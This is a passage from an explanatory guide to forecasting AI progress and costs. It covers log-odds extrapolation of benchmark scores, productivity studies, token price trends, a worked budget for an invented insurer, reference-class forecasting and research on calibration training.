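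Rearranging the equation gives a scale on which steady progress is a straight line:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is called the log-odds, and equal steps in it multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If the odds triple every few months, a score of 2% becomes 6%, then 16%, 36%, 62%, 83% and 94%. Someone who saw only the first two scores and extended them in a straight line would expect about 26% for the last one.

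Todd made a version of this mistake in 2025, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. In hindsight, Todd writes, it was the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 and the rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81. Todd's forecasts improved after Todd corrected for this and gave more weight to the faster recent trend.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this S-shaped equation mainly because it is simple, and scores on chess puzzles and law exams need not follow the same curve. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits the same shape to the best scores over time, including those on SWE-bench Verified. Other S-shaped curves would fit about as well in the middle but differ near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses ordinary logarithms for time horizons, which have no ceiling.

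### FrontierMath from two starting points

Measured progress on the FrontierMath benchmark depends heavily on the starting score. The best score jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and it was 40.7% a year later. That is a gain of 38.7 percentage points from the score just before the announcement, but only 16.7 from the score just after it.

With a starting score of 2%, the odds rose from 0.0204 (2 ÷ 98) to 0.686 (40.7 ÷ 59.3) during 2025, a factor of about 34. Another year at that pace would bring the odds to 23, or a score of 96%. With a starting score of 24%, the odds only slightly more than doubled, and the same calculation gives 60%.

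| Score at the end of 2024 | Odds multiplied in 2025 by | Forecast for end of 2026, log-odds | Forecast, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 34 | 96% | 79% |
| 18.7% (o3, measured by Epoch AI) | 3.0 | 67% | 63% |
| 24% (o3, measured by OpenAI) | 2.2 | 60% | 57% |

The score had reached 94% by September 2026. The line from 2% would have reached about 90% by then, so even the most aggressive of these forecasts was slightly too low.

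Moving the starting point from 2% to 24% lowers the log-odds forecast by 36 points, while switching from a straight line to log-odds adds 17 points to the forecast that starts at 2% and only three to the one that starts at 24%. Yet both starting scores were correct within a few weeks of each other. Starting at 2% means assuming that a leap like o3 is part of a normal year, while starting at 24% means assuming it was a one-off. A forecaster in December 2025 couldn't know which was right, but could have calculated both forecasts and given a range that included them. The success of the higher forecast on one occasion doesn't prove that leaps always recur. Rounding in the 2% matters much less, since a true score of 1% or 3% would have changed the forecast to 98% or 94%.

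People who had just seen the leap made the opposite mistake and forecast too high. According to Epoch AI, the AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result among forecasts made before o3 came out, and about 10% above it among those made afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, probably in part because these errors cancelled out. Epoch AI's writer had thought 75% a reasonable forecast for 2025, partly because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The actual result was much lower in December 2025 but had passed 75% by September 2026.

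### How an old number halved a revenue forecast's accuracy

The AI Digest respondents forecast only about half of the yearly revenue rate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached by the end of 2025. Exponential growth bias probably didn't cause this underestimate, because many of those who explained their reasoning multiplied revenue by two or three, so they were assuming exponential growth but using too small a multiplier.

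They also multiplied an outdated number, because the survey's baseline used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The miss therefore splits into two parts:

forecast: $4.7 billion (the outdated baseline) × 3.4 = $16 billion

outcome: $6.4 billion (the true baseline) × 4.75 = $30.4 billion

The outcome was 1.9 times the forecast. The outdated baseline accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the low growth estimate for a factor of 1.40, so each explains about half of the gap. In dollars, the split depends on which error is corrected first. Correcting the baseline first adds $5.8 billion, and correcting growth then adds $8.6 billion. In the reverse order, correcting growth adds $6.3 billion and correcting the baseline adds $8.1 billion.

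The multiplier of 3.4 is only inferred from the median forecast. A respondent who tripled the quoted figure would have said $14.1 billion, and one who tripled the correct figure would have said $19.2 billion. A few people may also have forecast total revenue for the year instead of the rate at its end. In the 33 explanations Epoch AI read, two people clearly did this, nine clearly didn't, and the rest were too vague to tell.

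Fresh data would therefore have fixed half the problem with almost no effort. Forecasters can check whether a figure is out of date by comparing its age with its doubling time. Something that grows 4.75-fold in a year doubles about every five months, so a five-month-old figure shows roughly half the current value. Wrong guesses about growth are harder to correct, and even people who expect rapid progress can guess too low. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

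### Misjudging what AI does today

Managers who rarely use AI, like many of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, may have an out-of-date picture of what it can do. If AI agents' time horizons double every seven months, someone who last seriously tried one 18 months ago is picturing an agent with a sixth of today's horizon.

People who use AI all day can also misjudge how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. AI was then randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their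 time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a detailed description of the study, predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models from before coding agents became common, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the slowdown might not apply to later models. An executive who cites it in late 2026 as evidence that AI slows programmers down is making the mistake of relying on an old version.

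When METR (2026) repeated the experiment starting in August 2025, AI cut working time by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges were a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second, so neither result rules out no effect. METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concludes that AI was probably making programmers faster by early 2026, but it can't tell from its data how much faster.

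METR's other estimates are larger but less certain. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven of METR's technical staff, but only on tasks they chose to do with an agent, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the real benefit. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. People use AI for extra jobs that are quick but less important, such as building a dashboard nobody had asked for. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could inspect the work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

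Respondents to the same survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiplier of 2.5 in March 2027. By their estimates, the multiplier grew by about 54% in the first year and would grow by 25% in the second. The slowdown they expected could reflect sound judgment or the familiar habit of assuming that growth will slow. METR hopes to ask the same people again.

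Records of output are safer than impressions, but they still need interpretation because an increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in useful work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' total output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

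METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about these gains, reasoning that they are more used to judging the returns on AI spending. That is plausible, but METR hasn't tested it. The insurer can do better by having its auditor run the newest agent on the 500 claims in the same week that the executives make their forecasts.

### When the trend bends

Forecasters who correct for underestimating AI progress can end up overestimating it. AI Digest's respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 88% during 2025, but it reached only 80.9%. Some had argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and others pointed out that AI companies were working hard on this benchmark. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right and is puzzled that they led to a forecast that was too high.

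One possible reason is that the curve levelled off below 100%. Between 5% and 10% of the questions are probably faulty, and the models that Epoch AI had tried could together solve only 87%. If 87% was the real ceiling, the odds (the score divided by its distance from 87%) multiplied by 2.8 during the year. That is close to the 2.9 implied by the forecast of 88% with a ceiling of 100%. In that case, the respondents judged the pace correctly but didn't account for the lower ceiling. However, 87% is only what models had managed so far, and Epoch AI doesn't rule out chance.

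Several forecasters argued that progress on Cybench's hacking contests would slow because the tasks were hard, or because companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. Progress didn't slow, and the score ended the year 20 points above the median forecast. People who argued for fast progress on one benchmark and slow progress on another were wrong both times, though their arguments sounded sensible. It is still worth asking what would break the trend, but the answers should mostly widen the forecast range. They should move the middle estimate only if they include a number, such as a known share of faulty questions.

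An older set of forecasts suggests that the correction should also depend on what is being forecast. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament about AI. Overall, the crowd neither overestimated nor underestimated the pace of progress. But it underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. When its forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. Results fell below the 10% quantile more often than between the 10% and 50% quantiles. Adding a few points to every forecast would have made many of them worse.

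Past data can't show when AI progress will slow, because the first half of an S-curve looks like exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to AI progress that matches past data more closely than METR's exponential does. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous, since its model has more adjustable parameters, and that the model assumes a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning models. The paper appeared in February, and in November METR still found exponential gains on tasks that a computer can check.

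### Trend lines for the insurer

Suppose the auditor reruns older agents on the 500 claims, with results that are again invented. The best agent from a year ago handles 100 claims, the best from six months ago handles 120, and today's best handles 200. The deadline is a year away.

| Rule for extending the trend | Claims handled at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Add the same number of claims as last year | 300 |
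| Repeat last year's step in log-odds | 320 |
| Repeat last year's step, with a ceiling of 410 claims | 302 |
| Continue the pace of the last six months in log-odds | 374 |

The ceiling of 410 assumes that agents can learn to handle all 400 complete files but will never handle more than today's 10 incomplete ones. Around the middle of the S-curve, switching from a straight line to log-odds adds only 20 claims, and applying the ceiling removes nearly all of them. Using six months of history instead of twelve changes the forecast by 54 claims.

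The operations director's middle estimate of 300 matches the straight-line forecast. The agent went on to handle 390 claims, more than any of these rules gives, but the last rule would at least have made 350 look like a serious possibility. Before choosing a rule, the executives should find out why agents improved so much in the last six months. If the gain came from one vendor adding a feature that reads scanned forms, it may not repeat. The executives should give the faster pace more weight if every vendor's agent improved at once.

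## Forecasting what AI will cost

The insurer's executives have so far forecast how many claims an agent will handle, and have taken the software's cost of $600,000 a year as given. That cost needs a forecast too, and "the cost of AI" can mean at least five things:

- the price per token, the unit of text that providers bill for
- the price of a fixed level of capability, meaning the cheapest way to get work of a given quality
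- the price of the best model on sale
- the cost of a piece of work that the company accepts, including failed attempts and the wages of the people who check it
- the total bill

The price of AI and a company's total spending on it can move in opposite directions. An executive who has read that AI gets ten times cheaper every year may be right, and so may a colleague who has watched the company's AI bill double.

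### Which prices have fallen

The price per token of a given model changes slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 list prices and found that a given model's price fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a much faster fall, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. But Du's data go back to 2020 and track tiers rather than individual models, so they include older price falls and the arrival of cheaper models.

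The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen faster than the price per token, because new models do more for about the same price per token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. For example, an OpenAI model from January 2025 could score 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

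Economists who adjust prices for quality across the whole market, instead of looking for the cheapest option, find that prices fall more slowly. Zhu estimates a decline of about 40% a year. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimate about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The last column below shows what each rate would mean for the insurer if the rate continued for two years and each job used the same number of tokens.

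| What the estimate follows | Fall in one year | Price in two years of work that costs $1.00 today |
|---|---|---|
| One model's own list price (Zhu) | 7% | 87 cents |
| Price per token at constant capability (Zhu) | 40% | 36 cents |
| Quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | 70% | 9 cents |
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% | 0.6 cents |

A company that never changes its model is in the first row, while one that keeps switching to the cheapest model that is good enough is closer to the last. A manager's cost forecast therefore depends partly on whether the company will keep switching.

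The last row is probably too optimistic for real work. Epoch AI warned in February 2026 that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere. Zhu tested a related problem by removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data. The ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated price fall shrank by roughly half under two of Zhu's three statistical methods. Prices also fall faster for newer capabilities. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and less than fivefold a year two years later. The insurer can therefore expect the price of settling a whole claim, which agents have only recently become able to do, to fall faster than the price of drafting a letter.

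Prices also fall in jumps. Half of the decline that Zhu measured came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models arrived, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that near-frontier performance had become two to three times cheaper in eight days, a drop that anyone extrapolating from the previous half-year would have missed. For a one-year forecast, estimating how many such jumps are likely makes more sense than assuming a smooth monthly decline.

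The best model can get more expensive while all the weaker ones get cheaper, as Meta's releases in autumn 2026 show. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page lists what each model costs to run on an average task in its index.

| Model, at its highest effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |

Muse Spark 1.3 was on sale by early September. Muse Wonder scores seven points higher and costs nearly three times as much. Muse Ember, which came out in November, scores one point lower than Spark and costs one-seventeenth as much. A manager who always wants the best model would have seen costs rise, while one satisfied with September's quality would have seen them fall, even though both bought from the same company. Changes in the price of the best model over a longer period are harder to determine, because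 Artificial Analysis changes the tasks in its index and the costs from different versions aren't comparable.

The cost of accepted work matters most to the insurer, but there is the least evidence about it. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This doesn't contradict Roodman and Bye, because Zhu's data were limited. Zhu had to apply one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026, to all earlier months, and had data on few of the cheapest models. Neither estimate includes human checking. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, since it includes retries and the person who signs off. That is only a conjecture, but a new model doesn't lower that person's wages.

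### Why the bill can grow while prices fall

Models often get better results by reasoning for longer, and customers pay for every token of that reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two effort settings of Muse Spark 1.3 on a banking test. The higher setting used 28% more reasoning and raised the score from 47% to 52%. On a test of office work, it used 62% more reasoning and raised the score modestly.

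Agents raise costs further by calling the model many times. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, puts a typical agent's task at 20 to 100 turns. At each turn, the model usually processes everything that came before. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 210,000 tokens in a 20-turn task and about 5 million, or 24 times as many, in a 100-turn task.

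Most of those tokens are repeats, and providers charge less for them. Muse Ember costs 10 cents per million tokens of new input and 0.4 cents per million tokens of repeated ("cached") input, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). With that discount, reading the 5 million tokens costs about 3 cents instead of 50. Claude Haiku 5.5 has the same prices as Muse Ember for new input and output, but costs almost three times as much per task because its cached input costs more and it writes about three times as many tokens. A manager who compared only the prices for new input and output would have expected the same bill from both vendors.

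Companies also find more uses for AI as it improves. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Much of that growth must come from new customers, so the total doesn't show how fast one company's usage grows. Customers' total spending on the platform also rose about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, even as the quality-adjusted price fell.

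The same data show how quickly buyers move to newer models. A leading model loses half of its share of spending within twelve weeks and has about 4% of that share left after a year. The pace depends on the work. In programming, the share halves in nine weeks, while in translation it doesn't decline at all, perhaps because older models already translate well enough. OpenRouter's customers can switch by changing a line of code, but Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with tested systems to move more slowly. An insurer whose auditor has to approve each new model would probably be slow to switch.

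### The insurer's bill

In this invented calculation, the insurer sends 20,000 routine claims a year to an AI agent and pays $1.00 per claim for model use. Over the next two years, the token price falls to a fifth of today's, but the new agent uses four times as many tokens per claim because it reads every attachment and double-checks its own decisions. The insurer is pleased with the new agent and sends it 100,000 claims a year, made up of all 50,000 of its routine claims and 50,000 from other kinds of insurance.

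An employee checks every claim the agent processes. Each check takes three minutes, which costs $2.00 at $40 an hour. The agent handles 40% of claims acceptably today. The calculation assumes this will rise to 60%, the operations director's middle estimate.

| | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Token price (today = 1) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Tokens per claim (today = 1) | 1 | 4 |
| Model use per claim | $1.00 | $0.80 |
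| Claims sent to the agent | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Bill for model use | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Bill including checking | $60,000 | $280,000 |
| Cost per accepted claim | $7.50 | $4.67 |

The token price falls by 80% and the cost per accepted claim falls by 38%, but the total bill more than quadruples. Whether the agent is worth the money depends on what the insurer would have paid its staff to settle the same claims. The cost per accepted claim is the total spent on the agent and on checking, divided by the number of claims that pass. This excludes the cost of settling the failed claims by hand, which the insurer would have paid anyway.

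In two years, checking claims will make up 71% of the bill. If tokens became free, the insurer would save $80,000 and still pay $200,000. Checking only every second claim would save $100,000, if the auditor allowed it. An executive who wants to forecast this bill should therefore spend more time watching employees check claims than reading about token prices.

Checking time could reverse the decision to buy. Of the assumed $600,000 yearly cost, $140,000 is for model use and checking on the 50,000 routine claims, and the rest is for licences and integration. If each check takes ten minutes instead of three, the yearly cost rises by about $233,000 and the break-even point rises from 60% of claims to 83%. At its actual result of 78%, the agent would then lose money, even though it beat the director's forecast by 18 points.

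### How the ranges multiply

Each factor in the calculation is uncertain. Suppose the executives give each one an 80% range from half the middle estimate to twice it.

| | 10% quantile | Middle | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token price (today = 1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tokens per claim (today = 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Claims sent to the agent | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Bill if every factor is in this column | $10,000 | $80,000 | $640,000 |

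The bottom row is much wider than an 80% range for the bill. If the factors are unrelated, all three will exceed their 90% quantiles only once in a thousand times. If they also follow bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale, their combined range on that scale is √3 times as wide as the range for one factor, so the multiplier is 2^√3, or about 3.3. The 80% range for the bill is then about $24,000 to $266,000.

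In practice the factors are related. A better agent may use more tokens per claim and lead the insurer to send it more claims. If the correlation between tokens per claim and the number of claims is 0.5, the multiplier rises to 4 and the range becomes $20,000 to $320,000. The insurer may instead let the agent use more tokens only because their price has fallen. If the correlation between price and tokens per claim is −0.5 and the number of claims is unrelated to either, the range narrows to about $30,000 to $213,000.

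Multiplying uncertain factors also makes the average bill higher than the middle estimate. The middle estimate is $80,000, and the bill can't fall below zero, but it can rise several hundred thousand dollars above that estimate. If the factors are unrelated, the average is $124,000. If many such companies each budgeted $80,000, half would stay within budget, but together they would overspend by 55%, even though none of their forecasts was biased. The finance department should therefore budget for the average and keep a reserve based on the 90% quantile.

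The executives can forecast the number of claims and the time per check themselves, because they know more than any outsider about how many claims they plan to send and how long a check takes. For token prices, they can take a range from published data, as long as it allows for prices staying flat or rising. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, suggests that tokens may now be as cheap as they will ever be, because AI companies are subsidising them to win customers. New models have tended to undercut old ones, so a lasting rise seems unlikely, but a single provider could still raise its prices during a two-year contract. Tokens per claim are the hardest to forecast because they depend on agents that nobody has built yet. The auditor can at least record how many tokens each agent uses when testing it on the 500 claims.

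### What companies expected to spend

The CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, asked US finance chiefs about AI spending around the end of 2025. The results are in the *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025, actual | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
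| Firms investing in AI | 59% | 85% |
| Median spending | $2,000 | $35,000 |
| Average spending | $5.8 million | $8.3 million |

The average was expected to rise by 44%, close to the 52% rise in planned spending per employee that Barrero, Bloom and colleagues found in March 2026. The median was expected to rise more than seventeenfold, mainly because so many firms had spent nothing in 2025 and planned to start. Neither figure shows how fast the insurer's own bill will grow, because a few very large spenders dominate the average and the median is sensitive to firms just starting to spend.

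Token prices also affect only part of this spending. Large firms expected to spend 54% of their 2026 AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, 31% on developing their own systems and 13% on hardware. A fixed monthly subscription doesn't get cheaper when tokens do, unless the vendor passes on the saving.

Nobody can score these expectations until firms report what they spent in 2026. Finance chiefs have a good record on costs in general. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance chiefs' year-ahead forecasts of unit costs, averaged by industry, closely matched the outcomes from 2022 to 2025. But averages hide the errors of individual firms, and most of a firm's costs change far less in a year than its AI bill. Cost also wasn't the main worry when finance chiefs made their 2026 forecasts. Among firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, 18% gave expense as a reason, while 42% said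 the technology was too immature.

### Reports of blown budgets

By mid-2026, several large companies were trying to limit their AI spending. Landymore reports that Uber capped it at $1,500 per employee per month. According to the URL of the TechCrunch story Landymore links to, the company had used up its budget in four months. If that budget was for the full year, Uber had been spending at three times the planned rate. The cap still allows $18,000 per employee a year, about 70 times what the median large firm in the CFO Survey expected to spend.

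A single user or agent can also run up costs quickly. According to Landymore, an employee at one company used more than $150,000 worth of tokens a month. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software executive whose agent wasted that amount in one weekend. That is a small loss for most companies, but it equals 8% of the $12,500 that the median small firm in the CFO Survey expected to spend on AI in all of 2026.

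Surveys suggest that overruns are common. Cawley (2026) reports in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that more than half of businesses say AI costs them significantly more than they expected. In *AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise*, Kelly (2026) reports that 89% of organisations scaled back or redesigned their AI plans in 2026 because of token costs. That figure comes from Cloudera, which sells data and AI software to businesses, and "redesigned" could mean anything from cancelling a project to choosing a cheaper model.

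These reports are weak evidence about the size of a typical error. Companies that stay within budget rarely make the news, and a survey answer of "significantly higher" could mean 20% or 200%. The reports also don't separate higher costs per task from greater use. A company that spends double its budget because staff found twice as many worthwhile tasks for AI may still have spent the money well, even though its forecast was poor. To learn from an overrun, a company needs to keep its forecasts of price, tokens per task and number of tasks, and compare each with the outcome.

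A spending cap makes the bill easier to forecast but makes it harder to forecast how much work the model will do. If the insurer limits model use to $150,000 a year, that pays for 187,500 claims at 80 cents each, but only 75,000 if each claim costs $2.00. The executives would then need a plan for the claims that arrive after the money runs out.

### Learning from other projects' overruns

Budget overruns long predate AI. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy", people's habit of forecasting a project from its own plan and neglecting how similar projects turned out. They proposed starting from the record of those projects instead. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, later developed this into a method called reference-class forecasting.

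In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One project in six overran by an average of 200%. Those projects would add 33 points to the average, so the other five-sixths must have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who has run only four or five projects may never have seen a bad overrun and may conclude that budgets are reliable.

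The insurer can apply the method to the cost of integrating the claims software, which makes up $200,000 of the yearly $600,000 in this invented example. First, the finance department lists the company's last ten software projects, including the ones people would rather forget. Then it divides each project's actual cost by its original budget and sorts the results:

0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 3.0

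The middle value in this list is 1.15 and the average is 1.38. The middle estimate for integration becomes $230,000 and the average $276,000, with perhaps a one-in-ten chance of a cost near $600,000. Using the average raises the yearly total to $676,000 and the break-even point from 300 claims to 338. Ten projects are a small sample, and the one that tripled in cost accounts for just over half of the average overrun. The finance department should still keep it in the list, because any bad overrun can look like a special case.

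The method works better for forecasting the cost of integration than the cost of model use. A software project has a budget for a defined piece of work, while the bill for model use depends on how much work the company decides to send to the model. Comparable records also cover only a short period, and a budget from 2024 was for models that few companies still use. The closest reference class would be the vendor's other insurance customers. The insurer could ask the vendor for each customer's token use per claim and total bill in the first and second years. It could insist on figures for every customer, because the vendor would otherwise choose the ones that make its product look cheap.

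## What calibration training does and does not teach

A company that has improved its questions and kept its scores can also give its forecasters calibration training, which is practice at matching confidence to accuracy. The training takes a few hours at most and requires no knowledge of AI, which makes it easy to provide but also limits what it can do for a forecast about AI.

### A training session

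Participants answer dozens of questions whose answers the trainer already knows. For a true/false question, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus, they also say how sure they are, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. For a numerical question, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, they give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The trainer then compares each person's stated confidence with their hit rate. Suppose the insurer's operations director answers 60 true/false questions, with these invented results.

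| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 80% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The director was 75% sure on average and right 67% of the time. The director was right more often when surer, but accuracy rose much less than confidence.

Forecasters seem to improve more from seeing a table of their own calibration than from seeing the right answers. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Those who saw their own calibration improved in a single step between the second and third sessions, while those who learned only the outcomes barely improved.

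Trainers also teach a few techniques. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a three- to four-hour commercial online course from Hubbard Decision Research. It uses imaginary bets like those in the director's interview, but with a spinning wheel instead of a bag of balls. Participants who would rather bet on the wheel than on their own answer should lower their stated confidence. For a 90% range, they test each end separately at 95%. According to the course, most people prefer the wheel at first but then don't widen their ranges enough, so participants learn to start with extremely wide ranges and narrow them.

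Participants then assume that their answer is wrong and explain why, much as the insurer's interviewer had the director explain a result of 410 claims. Many trainers also teach reference-class forecasting, the method the insurer used for its integration costs. For AI progress, it is hard to decide which past cases are similar. An executive could ask how often software vendors deliver a promised product on time, which suggests a cautious forecast, or how often the best score on a new AI benchmark has doubled within a year, which suggests a bold one. Training can get an executive to ask both questions, but it can't teach them which answer deserves more weight.

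### How much accuracy improves

In the classic experiment, *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. They learned a lot, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants used probabilities well enough to need no training.

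The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to take either a training course of less than an hour or no course. Both groups then spent about nine months forecasting political and economic events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four years of results.

| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
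| 1 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The paper's summary gives the improvement as 6% to 11%. A 10% improvement would lower an average Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18. That is a good result for an hour's work, but a company would need hundreds of questions to detect a difference of 0.02 in its executives' scores.

Government officials can improve after even less training. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to judge the chances that statements about international affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time. Before answering, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, about 6% better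 than the 0.291 for 643 officials who hadn't read this. Even the officials who had read it would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

Training firms and their customers report more impressive results. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post by an Open Philanthropy staff member, describes a shortened Hubbard session in which two newcomers went from gross overconfidence to perfect calibration. Perfect calibration is hard to establish with a short test. Hubbard's course teaches that well-calibrated people usually get 17 to 19 of 20 ranges right at 90% confidence, but someone whose ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time still has a 23% chance of getting at least 17.

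The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) claims that the consultancy's own staff tend to do well on calibration tests because underconfident colleagues balance overconfident ones. Even if that is true, a good group average is of little use to a company that plans from one person's forecast range.

### Which part of the error training removes

The director's answers to the 60 true/false questions have an average Brier score of 0.235. The score would have been 0.217 if each stated confidence had matched the share of answers the director got right at that confidence level. The rest of the error comes from not knowing the answers, which practice with probabilities doesn't change.

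In Friedman's experiment, 91% of the improvement among officials who read the briefing came from caution. Their probabilities averaged 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 points for the other officials. Friedman advises officials to move a "likely" judgment closer to 60% than to 90%. That would be bad advice for someone already well calibrated. When the Good Judgment Project's forecasters said 95%, for example, the event happened about 85% of the time.

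Kelly and Mandel's test of the Hubbard course shows that training can improve people's ranges while making them more underconfident on true/false questions. They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts 20 questions of each type before the course, and new sets of similar difficulty afterwards. The averages and test statistics in the paper imply that the analysts' 90% ranges contained the truth about 38% of the time before the course and about 74% afterwards. On the true/false questions, the analysts were already underconfident before the course, when they were about 70% sure on average and got 80% right. Afterwards they were about 62% sure and got 76% right.

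The analysts did not become more confident on the true/false questions, as they should have if training had made them better at judging what they knew. Those who improved most on one kind of question did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered people's confidence. Lower confidence helps executives whose ranges are too narrow but harms anyone who is already too cautious, so a trainer should test people before telling them to widen their ranges.

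*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), a follow-up to the 1980 experiments, found a similar limit. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff compared 15 people they had trained with 12 untrained people on 500 questions, half of them easy and half hard. Ideally, someone who gets 10 percentage points more of the easy questions right than the hard ones should also be 10 points more confident on the easy ones. For every 10-point rise in accuracy, untrained people's confidence rose by only about 4 points, and trained people's by about 3. The trained group was better calibrated overall, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that this may have been luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as the training questions.

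They also tested eight people, including themselves, who knew the research on overconfidence. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they had tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

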